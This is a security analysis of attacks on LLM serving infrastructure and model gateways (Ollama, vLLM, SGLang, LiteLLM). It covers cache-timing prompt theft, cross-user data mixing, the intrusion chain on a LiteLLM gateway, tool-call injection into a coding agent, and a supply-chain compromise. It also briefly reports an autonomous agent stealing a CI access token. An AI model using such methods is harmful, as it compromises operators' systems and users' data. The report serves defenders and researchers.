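Bleeding Llama only lets an attacker read data, but an earlier Ollama flaw, CVE-2024-37032, also let an attacker run programs. Wiz disclosed the earlier flaw in June 2024, and it affects versions before 0.1.34. When Ollama downloads a model, it receives a list of files, each labelled with a digest, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Ollama built a file name from this label without checking that it was a valid digest. A malicious model library could supply a file path instead and make Ollama write a file outside its model folder. In the container version, where Ollama ran with administrator rights, Wiz used this to change a system setting that determines what code other programs load, and gained remote code execution.

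After a memory leak, a company has to replace the keys that were in memory and work out whose conversations may have leaked. It can usually keep the server once it has updated Ollama and removed any unfamiliar models. If an attacker has run code on the server, the company has to assume that they left something behind and rebuild the machine.

vLLM, which is more common than Ollama in large deployments, had a code-execution flaw of its own. CVE-2025-24357 worked through a malicious model file. Some model files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data, and the instructions run when a program opens the file. The first fix could fail with older versions of PyTorch, the machine-learning library that vLLM uses. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, give the vulnerable versions as those before 0.8.0.

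Shi and colleagues also used the flaw to show what an intruder can do inside an inference server. vLLM keeps a table of where each user's data sits in the graphics processor's memory. They replaced the function that reads this table with one that always pointed to the first user's data. When two simulated users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves at the same time, both received a reply that greeted Alice. Alice's data stayed in the graphics processor until it appeared in Bob's reply, so software that watches files and network traffic for stolen data would have had little to detect.

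Memory errors can also let an attacker run code if they allow writing to memory as well as reading it. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes such a flaw in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers. The flaw was published on 26 November. Anyone who can reach the program's remote-computing component can write to chosen places in memory to crash the server or take it over. ThreatRoundup lists no public exploit. *DEF CON 34* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers had presented ten other flaws in llama.cpp at the DEF CON security conference in August.

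### What users of one server share

Alice's and Bob's data were close together because inference servers save money by sharing work. A graphics processor has to fetch the model's weights from memory to generate a token. If 30 people are waiting, the server can fetch the weights once and generate a token for each of them, which is called batching.

Servers also avoid repeating computation. For every token in a prompt, the model computes two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that it consults when it processes later tokens. The server stores them in a key-value cache. If two prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, the server can compute that part once and reuse it. This is prefix sharing, and it affects how long a user waits for the first token of an answer:

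time to first token ≈ waiting time + (prompt tokens − cached tokens) × time per token

Suppose a server takes 0.1 milliseconds to process each prompt token. A new prompt of 2,000 tokens takes 200 milliseconds, but if 1,900 of those tokens are already cached, it takes 10 milliseconds. An attacker who guesses another user's prompt and gets a fast reply can learn that someone recently sent the same text, without seeing that person's answer or exploiting a software flaw.

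Guessing a whole prompt at once is rarely practical, so an attacker would extend the guess a little at a time. One more correct token saves only 0.1 milliseconds in this example, which is small enough for ordinary variation in network speed to hide. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu et al., 2025), a paper for the NDSS security conference, describes a way around this on SGLang, another inference server. When requests are waiting, SGLang can first serve the one that shares the most text with its cache. The attacker uses a separate language model to suggest likely continuations, sends several of them together, and watches which reply comes back first. By repeating this, the attacker can rebuild the prompt token by token. The attack needs a server that several customers share, a victim's prompt that is still in the cache, and permission to send many requests.

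The most direct defence is to give each customer a separate cache. vLLM supports this with a salt, a secret value that an application adds to its requests so that only requests with the same salt can share cached work. The server then has to process common instructions once per customer, which takes more time and memory. Sharing only text that isn't secret reduces this extra work.

GIFT, the system that Shi and colleagues propose, addresses a different threat, an inference server that an attacker already controls. The server handles only encrypted prompts. A separate monitor, with about 5,600 lines of code, holds the keys and records which user owns each region of the graphics processor's memory. The monitor checks each computation before it starts and refuses any that would mix two users' data. This check would have blocked the attack on Alice and Bob. GIFT reduced vLLM's throughput by up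 to 4.1 per cent. A version that also protects data from the cloud provider reduced it by up to 10.7 per cent.

Shi and colleagues say GIFT isn't meant to protect against timing leaks, denial of service or wrong answers. Its design seems to rule out prefix sharing between users, since each piece of private data can have only one owner. This would also remove the timing signal, but they don't claim or test that. Their list of enabled optimisations doesn't mention prefix sharing, so the overhead figures probably don't include the performance lost without it.

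### Wrong answers, starvation and crashes

Sharing can also go wrong without an intruder. In 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a caching bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) presents GRIEF, a tool that searches for such faults. Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of varied inputs to see what breaks. Most fuzzers vary a single input, often by corrupting it. GRIEF sends only valid requests and varies their timing, overlap and cancellation, because many sharing faults appear only when particular requests interact.

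A language model can give different answers to the same prompt for harmless reasons, so GRIEF replays each suspicious run under controlled conditions. It finds the first token at which the original and the replay differ, and compares how likely the model considered each one during the replay:

Δ = log P(replayed token) − log P(original token)

Probabilities of 50 and 48 per cent give a Δ of about 0.04, which GRIEF filters out as a near tie. Probabilities of 90 and 0.1 per cent give a Δ of 6.8, which suggests that something other than chance changed the answer.

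Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each and reported 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers have confirmed ten, and two have CVE numbers. The paper's breakdown accounts for only 13 of the 15.

| Kind of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or shared state | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown for other users | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 1 |

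The corrupted state produced wrong answers that looked normal. The researchers gave a model school arithmetic problems alone, alongside a harmless request, and alongside a request that triggered the fault (CVE-2026-7141). On one problem, the model gave the correct total of 87 in all ten trials when the problem ran alone, but answered 63 in all ten under attack. Its working under attack was fluent but left out one of the numbers.

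The paper describes some wrong values as copied from another user's request, but its evidence is thin. The arithmetic example shows nothing from another request, and the corrupted answers stayed identical when the researchers changed the text of the attacking request. The attacker could therefore corrupt an answer but not control what it said. Another published example slightly overstates the damage. The model reached the right answer but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space, and the scoring program, which took the last number it found, marked the answer wrong. Even so, an agent that acts on corrupted answers could approve a wrong payment with no sign that anything had failed.

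With eight clients using a vLLM server, the median wait for a first token was 12.1 milliseconds. One attacker then repeatedly sent the same type of valid request for 47 minutes, never with more than one in progress. During that time, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The service recovered as soon as the attacker stopped.

The attacker's requests created extra work for the CPU that coordinates the server, and the operating system kept suspending the one process that every user depended on. This was the cause, rather than a long queue for the GPU. Limiting the number of requests would be a poor defence, since one at a time was enough. An operator also has to restrict request options that take a lot of computation, or give important applications their own server.

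The SGLang crash involved LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt one model to different tasks. A burst of individually valid requests for different adapters left the server with a wrong record of which adapters it had loaded, and it shut down. GRIEF found the crash in about two minutes, and replaying the requests crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds.

Ordinary access to the server is enough to trigger any of these faults, so an employee or someone with a stolen virtual key could do it. Zhao and colleagues tested small models on their own machines, so their results don't show how often the faults occur in commercial services, where other limits may apply.

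### The traces each attack leaves

Bleeding Llama is fairly easy to spot in request logs, if the operator keeps them. Ollama's log records the path and client address of each request, so an upload, a model creation (/api/create) and a push to another server (/api/push) in quick succession would stand out. These requests are rare on a server used only to answer questions. The log doesn't normally show where the model went, but a firewall record of the outgoing connection would. Process records show almost nothing, because Ollama itself carries out every step and starts no unusual program.

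Simple visits are a much weaker signal. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports 426,832 requests in four weeks to 14 decoys run by Vectoral, a company that sells fraud detection. About three-quarters of the requests were only for basic information, such as the software version or the list of models. An attacker looking for unpatched servers would request the same information, but nearly everyone else who scans the internet does too.

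| Attack | Request logs | Process, file and network records | Graphics processor and latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding Llama | Upload, model creation and push in sequence | New model; outgoing transfer to an unfamiliar address | Almost nothing |
| CVE-2024-37032 in Ollama | Download from an unfamiliar model library | Files outside the model folder; unexpected programs | Almost nothing |
| CVE-2025-24357 in vLLM | Often nothing, because the operator loads the file | Unexpected programs or connections when a model loads | Almost nothing |
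| Prompt theft through cache timing | Many similar prompts that grow slightly each time | Nothing | Small differences, easily lost in normal variation |
| Corrupted answers (GRIEF) | Ordinary successful requests | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| Starvation of other users (GRIEF) | Valid requests and no errors | Server process repeatedly suspended | Long waits for a first token; idle gaps on the graphics processor |
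| SGLang crash (GRIEF) | Normal traffic until shortly before the crash | Server process stops and restarts | Little warning |

Idle gaps on the graphics processor help distinguish starvation from ordinary overload, in which the processor stays busy while requests queue. After a crash like the SGLang one, the last request in the log may not be the cause, because the server can keep answering normally for a while after the requests that triggered the fault. An investigator needs the timing of the whole preceding burst and the adapter each request used.

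Corrupted answers are the hardest to detect, since the server reports success and the text reads well. An operator can send test questions with known answers at busy times and compare the results with those from an idle server. This test would catch a persistent fault, but could easily miss one that affects a single user for a few seconds.

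## The takeover of LiteLLM model gateways

In a post of 26 August 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an intruder who took over a LiteLLM model gateway, copied its keys, installed a cryptocurrency miner and left a way to return. The intruder's programs went straight to the few predictable places where a gateway keeps its secrets, whereas an attacker who leaks memory from an inference server gets whatever happens to be there.

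### Why a gateway is worth attacking

The provider keys are the most obvious thing to steal. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, notes that a single record in LiteLLM's database often holds an OpenAI key with a five-figure monthly spending limit. The virtual keys are useful too, because LiteLLM doesn't tie them to a network address by default, so a thief can use one from anywhere that can reach the gateway.

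Besides models, a LiteLLM gateway can connect agents to internal tools through MCP, and it usually runs with its own cloud permissions. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that about a third of cloud environments contain LiteLLM. That figure comes from Wiz's data, so it probably describes Wiz's customers better than companies in general.

An intruder can also change the messages that pass through the gateway. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* demonstrates this with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. The researchers controlled the gateway between the agent and its model, and added tool calls to the model's replies. The Hacker News (2026) reports that when the developer typed "hello", the attacker got a command line on the developer's machine. The attacker doesn't need to trick the model, because the agent can't tell an added tool call from one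 the model generated.

### The intrusion in six stages

Microsoft's sensors recorded a series of commands that all began in the gateway's own process.

The intruder started with the gateway's environment variables. LiteLLM often runs in a container as process 1, and Linux makes that process's variables readable in the file /proc/1/environ. The intruder's program read the file and picked out entries whose names suggested a secret. Its targets were provider keys, the database address and password, and the master key, the administrator's credential for the whole gateway. The program then tried three tools in turn to send the results out, in case one was missing or blocked by a firewall.

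In the second stage, the gateway process downloaded more malware. It saved a program to a temporary folder as "python3" and started it with options that made it look like a routine system service. It also used a shell script with several download methods and random file names. Anyone who checked only the list of running programs could easily have missed both.

The new program then checked whether it could get administrator rights without a password, listed the open network ports and searched for other intruders' cryptocurrency miners. The fourth stage prepared the machine for XMRig, a program that mines Monero. The intruder changed a processor setting to speed up this kind of mining, and deleted scheduled jobs that would have restarted rival miners.

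The fifth stage reached the database, which ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A short Python script found the database password, installed the software it needed to connect, and copied two tables. One held the model settings, which can include provider keys, and the other held the virtual keys. The script sent the data in small encoded pieces to an out-of-band callback address.

Finally, the intruder added an SSH key to a service account, which allows remote login without a password. Hidden programs restarted themselves if stopped, and the intruder marked some files so that ordinary delete commands would fail. Regular callbacks confirmed that the malware was still running. Updating LiteLLM would have closed the original hole but left all of this in place.

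Microsoft gives no times for the stages, and miners may not give a SOC early warning of database theft. The script in the fifth stage read the database password from the environment and needed nothing from the previous three stages, so an intruder could run it within seconds of getting in.

### What Microsoft observed and what it inferred

The commands, files and connections in the six stages come from Microsoft's records, but Microsoft inferred how the intruder got in. It has high confidence that the intruder probably exploited the gateway through its exposed network interface, and calls the activity "consistent with" a combination of two flaws, CVE-2026-42271 and CVE-2026-48710. It doesn't report seeing the request that exploited them.

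The main evidence for the inference is that the gateway process started the first commands. This is good evidence that the attack came through LiteLLM, but other routes into LiteLLM would leave the same evidence. For example, someone with the master key can make the gateway run programs without exploiting either flaw.

Microsoft doesn't name the victim or date the intrusion, so we can't tell whether a patch was available at the time. One malware file in its list is labeled "LiteLLM #2", which could mean that the account combines two intrusions or only that the file was the second sample. The records show the intruder collecting and sending credentials, which is reason enough to replace them all. Microsoft doesn't report that anyone used the stolen keys, and the size of any later loss is unknown.

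Some of the malware was unusually tidy, with explanatory comments and fallbacks for missing software. Microsoft says these features often appear in AI-generated code but does not conclude who or what wrote the malware. The same post covers intrusions into the document-retrieval system RAGFlow and the workflow platform Kestra.

### How the four flaws worked

CVE-2026-42271 was in the feature that lets a LiteLLM user test the connection to an MCP tool server before saving its settings. Some of these servers are programs that run on the same machine as LiteLLM, so their settings include a command to start them. LiteLLM ran whatever command the caller supplied. The test required only an ordinary virtual key, so anyone who stole one team's key could run programs on the machine that held every team's keys.

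The second flaw, CVE-2026-48710, could remove the need for a key. It was in Starlette, a library that LiteLLM and many other Python programs use to handle web requests. Starlette didn't properly check a request's Host header, which names the site the client wants to reach, so an attacker could use a malformed one to get past LiteLLM's login check. Horizon3.ai, which sells automated attack testing, reports in *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* that it combined the two flaws to run commands on a gateway without credentials.

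The combination works on LiteLLM versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 with Starlette 1.0.0 or earlier. Updating only Starlette stops attackers without a key from using this route, but leaves the connection test open to anyone with one. Two companies running the same version of LiteLLM could therefore face different risks, and an inventory that lists applications but not their libraries won't show the difference.

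CVE-2026-59822 came from an attempt to support two kinds of login. LiteLLM's MCP interface accepts the gateway's own keys and also tokens for outside services such as GitHub, which it passes on for those services to check. If a token failed LiteLLM's check, the software handled it as a possible token for an outside service and replaced the failed login with an empty user record. The rest of the program treated that record as a successful login, so any made-up token, even a single letter, was accepted.

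GitLab's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) warns that an attacker could list and call the tools configured on the gateway. Shriki describes narrower access, in which the empty user record could reach tools that an administrator had opened to every key. LiteLLM's documentation recommends that setting for low-risk tools, such as internal knowledge bases and calendars. A company that followed this advice would have exposed its internal documents but probably not its production database. According to CyberExperts, LiteLLM version 1.84.0 passes a token on only if the target tool server is set up for outside logins, and refuses the request if it can't identify the server.

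CVE-2026-42208 is an SQL injection flaw. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. LiteLLM checks a caller's key by looking it up in its database, and the affected versions pasted the key into the text of the query. An attacker could send a "key" that contained SQL, and the database would execute it. Because the flaw was in the login check, the attacker didn't need to log in. The corrected version sends the key separately from the query, so the database treats it only as a value to look up.

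### Disclosure, attack and official listing

CISA keeps a catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and sets federal agencies a deadline for fixing each one. Many companies use the catalogue to decide what to patch first. CISA added the LiteLLM entries weeks after the vulnerabilities were disclosed.

| Date in 2026 | Flaw | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | CVE-2026-42271 | Disclosed as a flaw that requires a key |
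| 20 April, 21:14 UTC | CVE-2026-42208 | LiteLLM publishes an advisory in its own repository |
| 24 April, 16:17 UTC | CVE-2026-42208 | The advisory enters GitHub's global database |
| 26 April, 04:24 UTC | CVE-2026-42208 | Sysdig records the first attempt |
| 26 May | CVE-2026-48710 | Public disclosure |
| 1 June | CVE-2026-42271 with CVE-2026-48710 | Horizon3.ai confirms that the combination needs no key |
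| June | CVE-2026-42271 | Enters CISA's catalogue |
| 8 July | CVE-2026-59822 | Public CVE record appears |
| 2 September | CVE-2026-59822 | Enters CISA's catalogue, with a deadline of 16 September |

The connection-test flaw had been public for at least six weeks before CISA listed it. CISA listed the failed token check 56 days after its CVE record was published, based on the publication date in Lutra Security's *LiteLLM* (2026). The listings show that attackers had begun exploiting both flaws by then, but nobody has published the date of the first attack on either, so it is unclear how quickly attackers acted.

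Horizon3.ai's timeline dates the fix for the connection test, in version 1.83.7, to 8 May. But Clark was already telling users to install that version on 27 April, so the fix was available by then.

Reports differ on how soon attackers first exploited the database flaw. The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) puts the first attack within 36 hours of the bug becoming public. SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* dates the advisory to 20 April and says exploitation followed "days after".

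Both figures come from Clark, who correctly calculates the interval as 36 hours and seven minutes from when the advisory entered GitHub's global database. But LiteLLM had published the same advisory in its own repository on 20 April, and the interval from then is five days, seven hours and ten minutes. Clark uses the later starting point because many automatic security alerts draw on the global database. The shorter interval is a fair measure of how much warning a company relying on those alerts would have had, but it may overstate the attackers' speed, since they could have read the advisory nearly four days earlier.

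Zenity, which ran its own decoys, also saw attackers exploit a critical LiteLLM flaw within five days of disclosure. A SOC that waited for CISA to add either flaw to its catalogue would have acted too late. CISA still hadn't added the database flaw when Clark published on 27 April.

The attempt was well prepared. The attacker went directly to the three tables that hold virtual keys, provider credentials and the gateway's environment settings, and ignored those that list users and teams. When one query got the capitalisation of a table name wrong, the attacker retried with the exact spelling. Clark infers that the attacker had read LiteLLM's source code or had help from a language model. The requests came in two bursts from two addresses on the same network, with the same client software, so one operator was probably behind both.

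Sysdig saw no sign that the attacker obtained a working key. Nobody used a stolen credential afterwards, and two attempts to reach the key-management functions were made without a login. The Hacker News calls this "active exploitation", which is reasonable for an attack on a live flaw, but Clark says it isn't a confirmed compromise.

A gateway updated only to fix these four flaws would still be out of date. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) covered two more LiteLLM flaws in October. *3 flaws exploited* (Torres, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck listed another, which lets attackers run system commands, as exploited on 26 November. *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10…* (OffSeq, 2026) describes a flaw published on 6 December that lets a stranger read files on the gateway and has the maximum severity score of 10. OffSeq knew of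 no exploitation that day.

### What Wiz's decoys recorded

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* analyzes 90 days of records from the company's honeypots, which imitated LiteLLM, Ollama, the vector database ChromaDB and several tools for building agents. It groups the attacks into three patterns: attacks through MCP, blind prompt injection, and methods that intruders had adapted to AI software after getting in.

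Wiz doesn't publish the number of decoys, attacks or attackers, or the study's start and end dates. The study is therefore good evidence of what attackers do, but not of how often they do it or which method is most common. Wiz also sells products that find and monitor AI software.

In the clearest LiteLLM case, the attacker exploited the connection-test flaw by submitting settings for a fake tool server. The command that was supposed to start the server downloaded a cryptocurrency miner instead, then sent back the reply a real tool server would give, so LiteLLM reported a successful test. The command also deleted the miner's files while the miner was still running, which Linux allows, so a later search of the disk would have found little.

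Attackers also hid the results of their commands in the descriptions of fake tools, which LiteLLM returned to them as part of the test. This needs no separate connection to the attacker's server, so a firewall that blocks unusual outgoing traffic wouldn't stop it.

Wiz also reports exploitation of the failed token check, but the example it prints is weak evidence. The attacker used a one-letter token to request the gateway's list of models at the ordinary address for model requests, while the flaw is in the separate MCP interface. The same request would also work on a gateway with no login, so the attacker may have been looking for one of those. CISA's listing of the flaw is better evidence, since CISA requires evidence of exploitation, though it doesn't publish what it relied on.

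Other intruders looked for the master key in the running program. Wiz recorded commands, written by someone who knew the software well, that loaded LiteLLM's own code and looked up the variable that holds the key. Keeping the key out of files may protect it from a general-purpose password stealer, which searches files, but not from this method.

The method may not have worked. The printed command starts a new Python process, which would normally load a fresh copy of LiteLLM with no key in it and wouldn't have access to the running server's memory. Wiz says the attackers used the command to extract the key, but doesn't show the output. In the same sessions, the attackers also searched LiteLLM's usual configuration files, and they could also have found the key in the environment variables that Microsoft's intruder read.

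Attackers asked the model to state its name on decoys that accepted LiteLLM's example master key. The answer helps them decide whether to steal the provider key, use the model at the owner's expense or move on. Wiz adds that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to the combination of the connection-test and Starlette flaws, but offers no evidence of its own.

Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports attempts to abuse a different connection test, which checks whether LiteLLM can reach a model provider. The caller can name the server to contact, and LiteLLM then sends the stored provider key to that server. An earlier fix rejected a caller-supplied address in the main part of a request but didn't check nested settings, so attackers put the address there. During the attack, the gateway makes an ordinary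 connection to the server the attacker named and runs no unfamiliar program.

### Gateways that accepted the example key

LiteLLM's setup guide uses "sk-1234" as an example master key. In February 2026, Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways through Shodan and tested whether they accepted that key. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that 294 of them, or 9.6 per cent, did.

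That total combines two mistakes. On 191 of the gateways, nobody had set a master key, so they would have accepted any value. The other 103, about 3 per cent of those scanned, still had the example key from the guide. Before version 1.82.0, LiteLLM gave every caller administrator rights if it started without a master key. A later version changed that behaviour, but no update can replace an example key that an administrator typed in.

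The scan covers only gateways visible to Shodan, so it excludes the many that companies run on private networks. Some of the 294 may have been honeypots. When Wiz scanned again in August, it found more than 85,000 apparent LiteLLM gateways but judged that most were honeypots or test systems. Wiz warns against comparing the two counts, and there is no current figure for real gateways with the example key.

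Anyone with the master key can usually run programs on the machine too, because LiteLLM lets an administrator register a local tool server, and the gateway starts whatever program the administrator names. The June report in The Hacker News describes this as an intentional feature that the security patches do not change. Shriki found another way to run code, using guardrails, the checks that LiteLLM applies to prompts and answers. Administrators could write these checks in Python, and the affected versions ran the code with full rights inside the container.

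Wiz and LiteLLM disagree about the severity of the guardrail flaw, CVE-2026-59821. Wiz emphasises that it gives complete control of the gateway's container. LiteLLM scores it 2.1 out of 10 because only an administrator can exploit it, and LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on a missing master key. The score makes sense for a well-run gateway, where administrators already have wide powers. But on the 294 gateways in the scan, anyone could act as an administrator, so the flaw was as dangerous as one that needs no login.

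Shriki also used an administrator's rights to reach the surrounding cloud account. LiteLLM can forward requests to any address an administrator chooses, including the internal service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. In Wiz's test, the gateway returned those credentials. No report describes an attacker doing this to a real company. Wiz accepts that the forwarding feature arguably works as intended. LiteLLM hasn't changed it, so the best protection is to limit what the gateway's cloud account can do.

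Even a strong master key fails if it leaks. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces a malicious release in October to a master key for another of the project's tools. The maintainers had exposed that key in May and never revoked it.

### The earliest sign of each stage

The earliest possible sign of the intrusion Microsoft reported is in the web requests, before any stage of the attack began. If the intruder used the two flaws Microsoft suspects, the log would show a request to LiteLLM's connection test with a strange Host header. Few people test tool connections on a production gateway, and they normally do it from inside the company. But many web logs record the address and leave out the Host header, so an operator may have to turn on Host header logging in advance.

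| Stage | Earliest sign | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Connection-test request from an unfamiliar address, with an unusual Host header | Web request log |
| 1. Reading the environment | Gateway starts a shell or a new Python process, which opens /proc/1/environ | Process ancestry and command lines |
| 2. Downloading malware | Gateway contacts a bare IP address; new program appears in a temporary folder | Network and file records |
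| 3. Surveying the machine | Rapid checks for administrator rights, open ports and other miners | Process records |
| 4. Preparing to mine | Change to processor settings; deleted scheduled jobs | Process and system records |
| 5. Copying the database | Gateway installs database software, then something reads whole tables of keys | Process records; database audit log |
| 6. Staying in | New SSH key; files that resist deletion; regular callbacks | File records; domain-name lookups |

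Microsoft considers the earliest high-value sign of a takeover to be the gateway starting a shell or another unexpected program. A gateway normally receives and forwards requests, so it should rarely start other programs for innocent reasons. The main exception is a gateway that legitimately runs local tool servers. New child processes are normal there, so a SOC needs a list of approved programs to recognize the unexpected ones.

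The first stage also left a trace on the network. If the company had allowed the gateway to contact only its model providers, the firewall would have blocked the outgoing transfer and logged each failed attempt. The intruder's habit of trying three tools in turn would have made these failures easier to notice.

The database theft is harder to recognise from the database's side. The intruder connected from the gateway's machine with the gateway's password, so a login record would look normal. The queries were different, because LiteLLM usually looks up the key or model that a request needs, while the intruder copied entire tables. An audit log that includes the text of queries would show this, but many companies leave this logging off because it slows the database and takes up space.

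Process ancestry would miss several of the other LiteLLM attacks. The SQL injection runs inside the database and starts no program on the gateway. Its traces are in the Authorization header, the part of a web request that carries the key. Most operators keep that header out of their logs because the logs would then contain working keys. A filter in front of the gateway can check the header for SQL without storing it. The database's error log may also help, because the attacker that Sysdig observed had to guess how many columns the query needed, and each wrong guess normally produces an error.

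When an attacker exploits the failed token check, the gateway records a tool call with no key or team attached. If the attacker uses the example master key, every request looks like it came from a legitimate administrator, and the most useful clue is the network address. An attacker who abuses the provider connection test leaves an outgoing connection to a server that isn't a model provider.

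## The poisoned LiteLLM packages of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which most Python software downloads its components. This was a software supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with a product people trust and waits for them to install it. The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers ran on their software.

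### From the scanner to the gateway

Aqua Security develops the Trivy scanner on GitHub, where one automated job ran with the project's own privileges even when an outsider triggered it. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that in late February an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited this job and stole a powerful access token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, so the intruder may have seen the new ones too.

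On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used the access that remained to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. It also moved 76 of the 77 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service. A tag is a label that its owner can point at different code, so a build that used the same version tag as the day before could receive the attackers' code. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes a description of the group's method as a cycle in which it poisons a tool that programmers use, steals the credentials of programmers who install it, and uses those credentials to poison the tools they write.

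LiteLLM's build servers, which test and package each release, then ran the malicious scanner. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in their own process. The build didn't specify which version of Trivy to install, every step shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI, which the scanner didn't need but could read.

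The attackers uploaded the two versions directly to PyPI, and no matching release existed on GitHub. It is less certain how the publishing token leaked. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) attributes the leak to Trivy's GitHub component, but Dholakia and Jaff say all their builds ran on CircleCI, a different service. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* describes the exact machine and channel as unconfirmed.

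### Discovery, and how long the packages were available

The malware was discovered because it crashed a computer at FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research tools. A plugin in the code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM as one of its components. Version 1.82.8 contained a file that Python runs every time it starts. The file launched another Python process to steal data, but that process also ran the file and launched another, and so on until the machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls this a bug in the malware. Callum McMahon, who reported the attack to PyPI, used Claude to confirm the malicious file in an isolated container (Willison, 2026).

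PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says two hours and 32 minutes passed between the packages' upload and their quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says they were live for "about 40 minutes", a figure that most later accounts repeat but that is probably wrong. The clock times below add PyPI's intervals to the time of the first upload.

| Time on 24 March (UTC) | Event | Source |
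|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | Version 1.82.7 appears | LiteLLM |
| 10:52 | Version 1.82.8 appears | FutureSearch |
| 11:19 | Quarantine, if it took 40 minutes | LiteLLM |
| 11:58 | First user report reaches PyPI | PyPI |
| 13:11 | Quarantine | PyPI |
| 13:38 | Quarantine | Snyk |

If LiteLLM's figure were right, PyPI would have acted before anyone complained. The download count also supports the longer period. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, which over 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, compared with the usual 1,700 or so for all versions of LiteLLM together. The download count doesn't measure the number of victims, though, because one build server can fetch the same package many times.

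The difference matters when checking old logs because LiteLLM's published scanning scripts look by default only at jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44. By PyPI's figures, that misses the last 27 minutes in which the packages were available. LiteLLM also advises treating any installation up to 16:00 as suspect, which is late enough to cover every account of when they were removed.

### What the malware did

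The malware first collected credentials. It searched for SSH keys, cloud and database passwords, Kubernetes settings and cryptocurrency wallets, and copied environment variables. It encrypted the results and sent them to litellm.cloud, a lookalike of the project's own domain.

The malware then tried to spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. If the infected machine held a Kubernetes access token, the malware read the cluster's stored secrets and tried to start a container with administrator rights on every machine in the cluster, to install a back door there. It also tried to install the back door on the infected machine itself, disguised as a system monitoring service. The back door would let the attackers send further programs later. Uninstalling LiteLLM would not have removed the back door or invalidated the stolen passwords.

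Patching was no defence, because the malicious code arrived as an update. Companies that installed new versions automatically were more at risk than those that neglected updates. Login controls on the gateway didn't help either, because they only restrict who can send it requests. The malicious code was already inside the program and ran with the permissions of whoever had started it. In version 1.82.7 the code was in the gateway component, but in version 1.82.8 it ran whenever a Python process started, even on a laptop or build server that might never have run a gateway. SOCRadar names several agent and machine-learning frameworks, including CrewAI and MLflow, that could have installed LiteLLM as a dependency without anyone choosing it.

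### Potential exposure and confirmed theft

In August, three security companies published analyses of files the attackers had collected. CloudSEK (2026), which sells monitoring for AI infrastructure, matched the files to more than 2,500 companies. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) counted 433,909 files in a 153 GB archive and linked 118,829 records from build servers to 2,488 company domains. SOCRadar analysed records for 2,188 organisations. The near-identical file totals suggest that the companies worked from the same stolen archive, so their counts are not independent.

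CloudSEK's report gives a total of 434,000 "pipelines potentially exposed". CloudSEK told The Hacker News (2026) that the number counts captured files and theft events, not separate build pipelines, and that the list of organisations is not a victim count. The attackers did take the files, but matching a file to a company doesn't establish that the file belongs to that company, that its secrets still worked, or that anyone used them. Cisco, NVIDIA, Siemens and Volkswagen all appear on the list, but Volkswagen's entry shows 2,242 build runs and no secrets. SOCRadar found one entry whose 3,459 secrets came from only six files.

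It is also hard to tell which company a record belongs to. Hudson Rock found a SiriusXM email address in one record, but the record came from the servers of AdsWizz, a SiriusXM subsidiary. Many other records contain working passwords but nothing to identify the owner, so nobody can warn the affected companies.

Most of this exposure didn't come from the LiteLLM packages. SOCRadar found that 2,085 of its 2,188 organisations (95 per cent) appear in the data before 24 March, the day the packages were released. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy build. The other 103 organisations first appear on the day of the LiteLLM release, and Trivy may account for some of those too. The data come largely from build servers, so they may miss many developers' laptops. The number of organisations that lost secrets through LiteLLM itself remains unknown.

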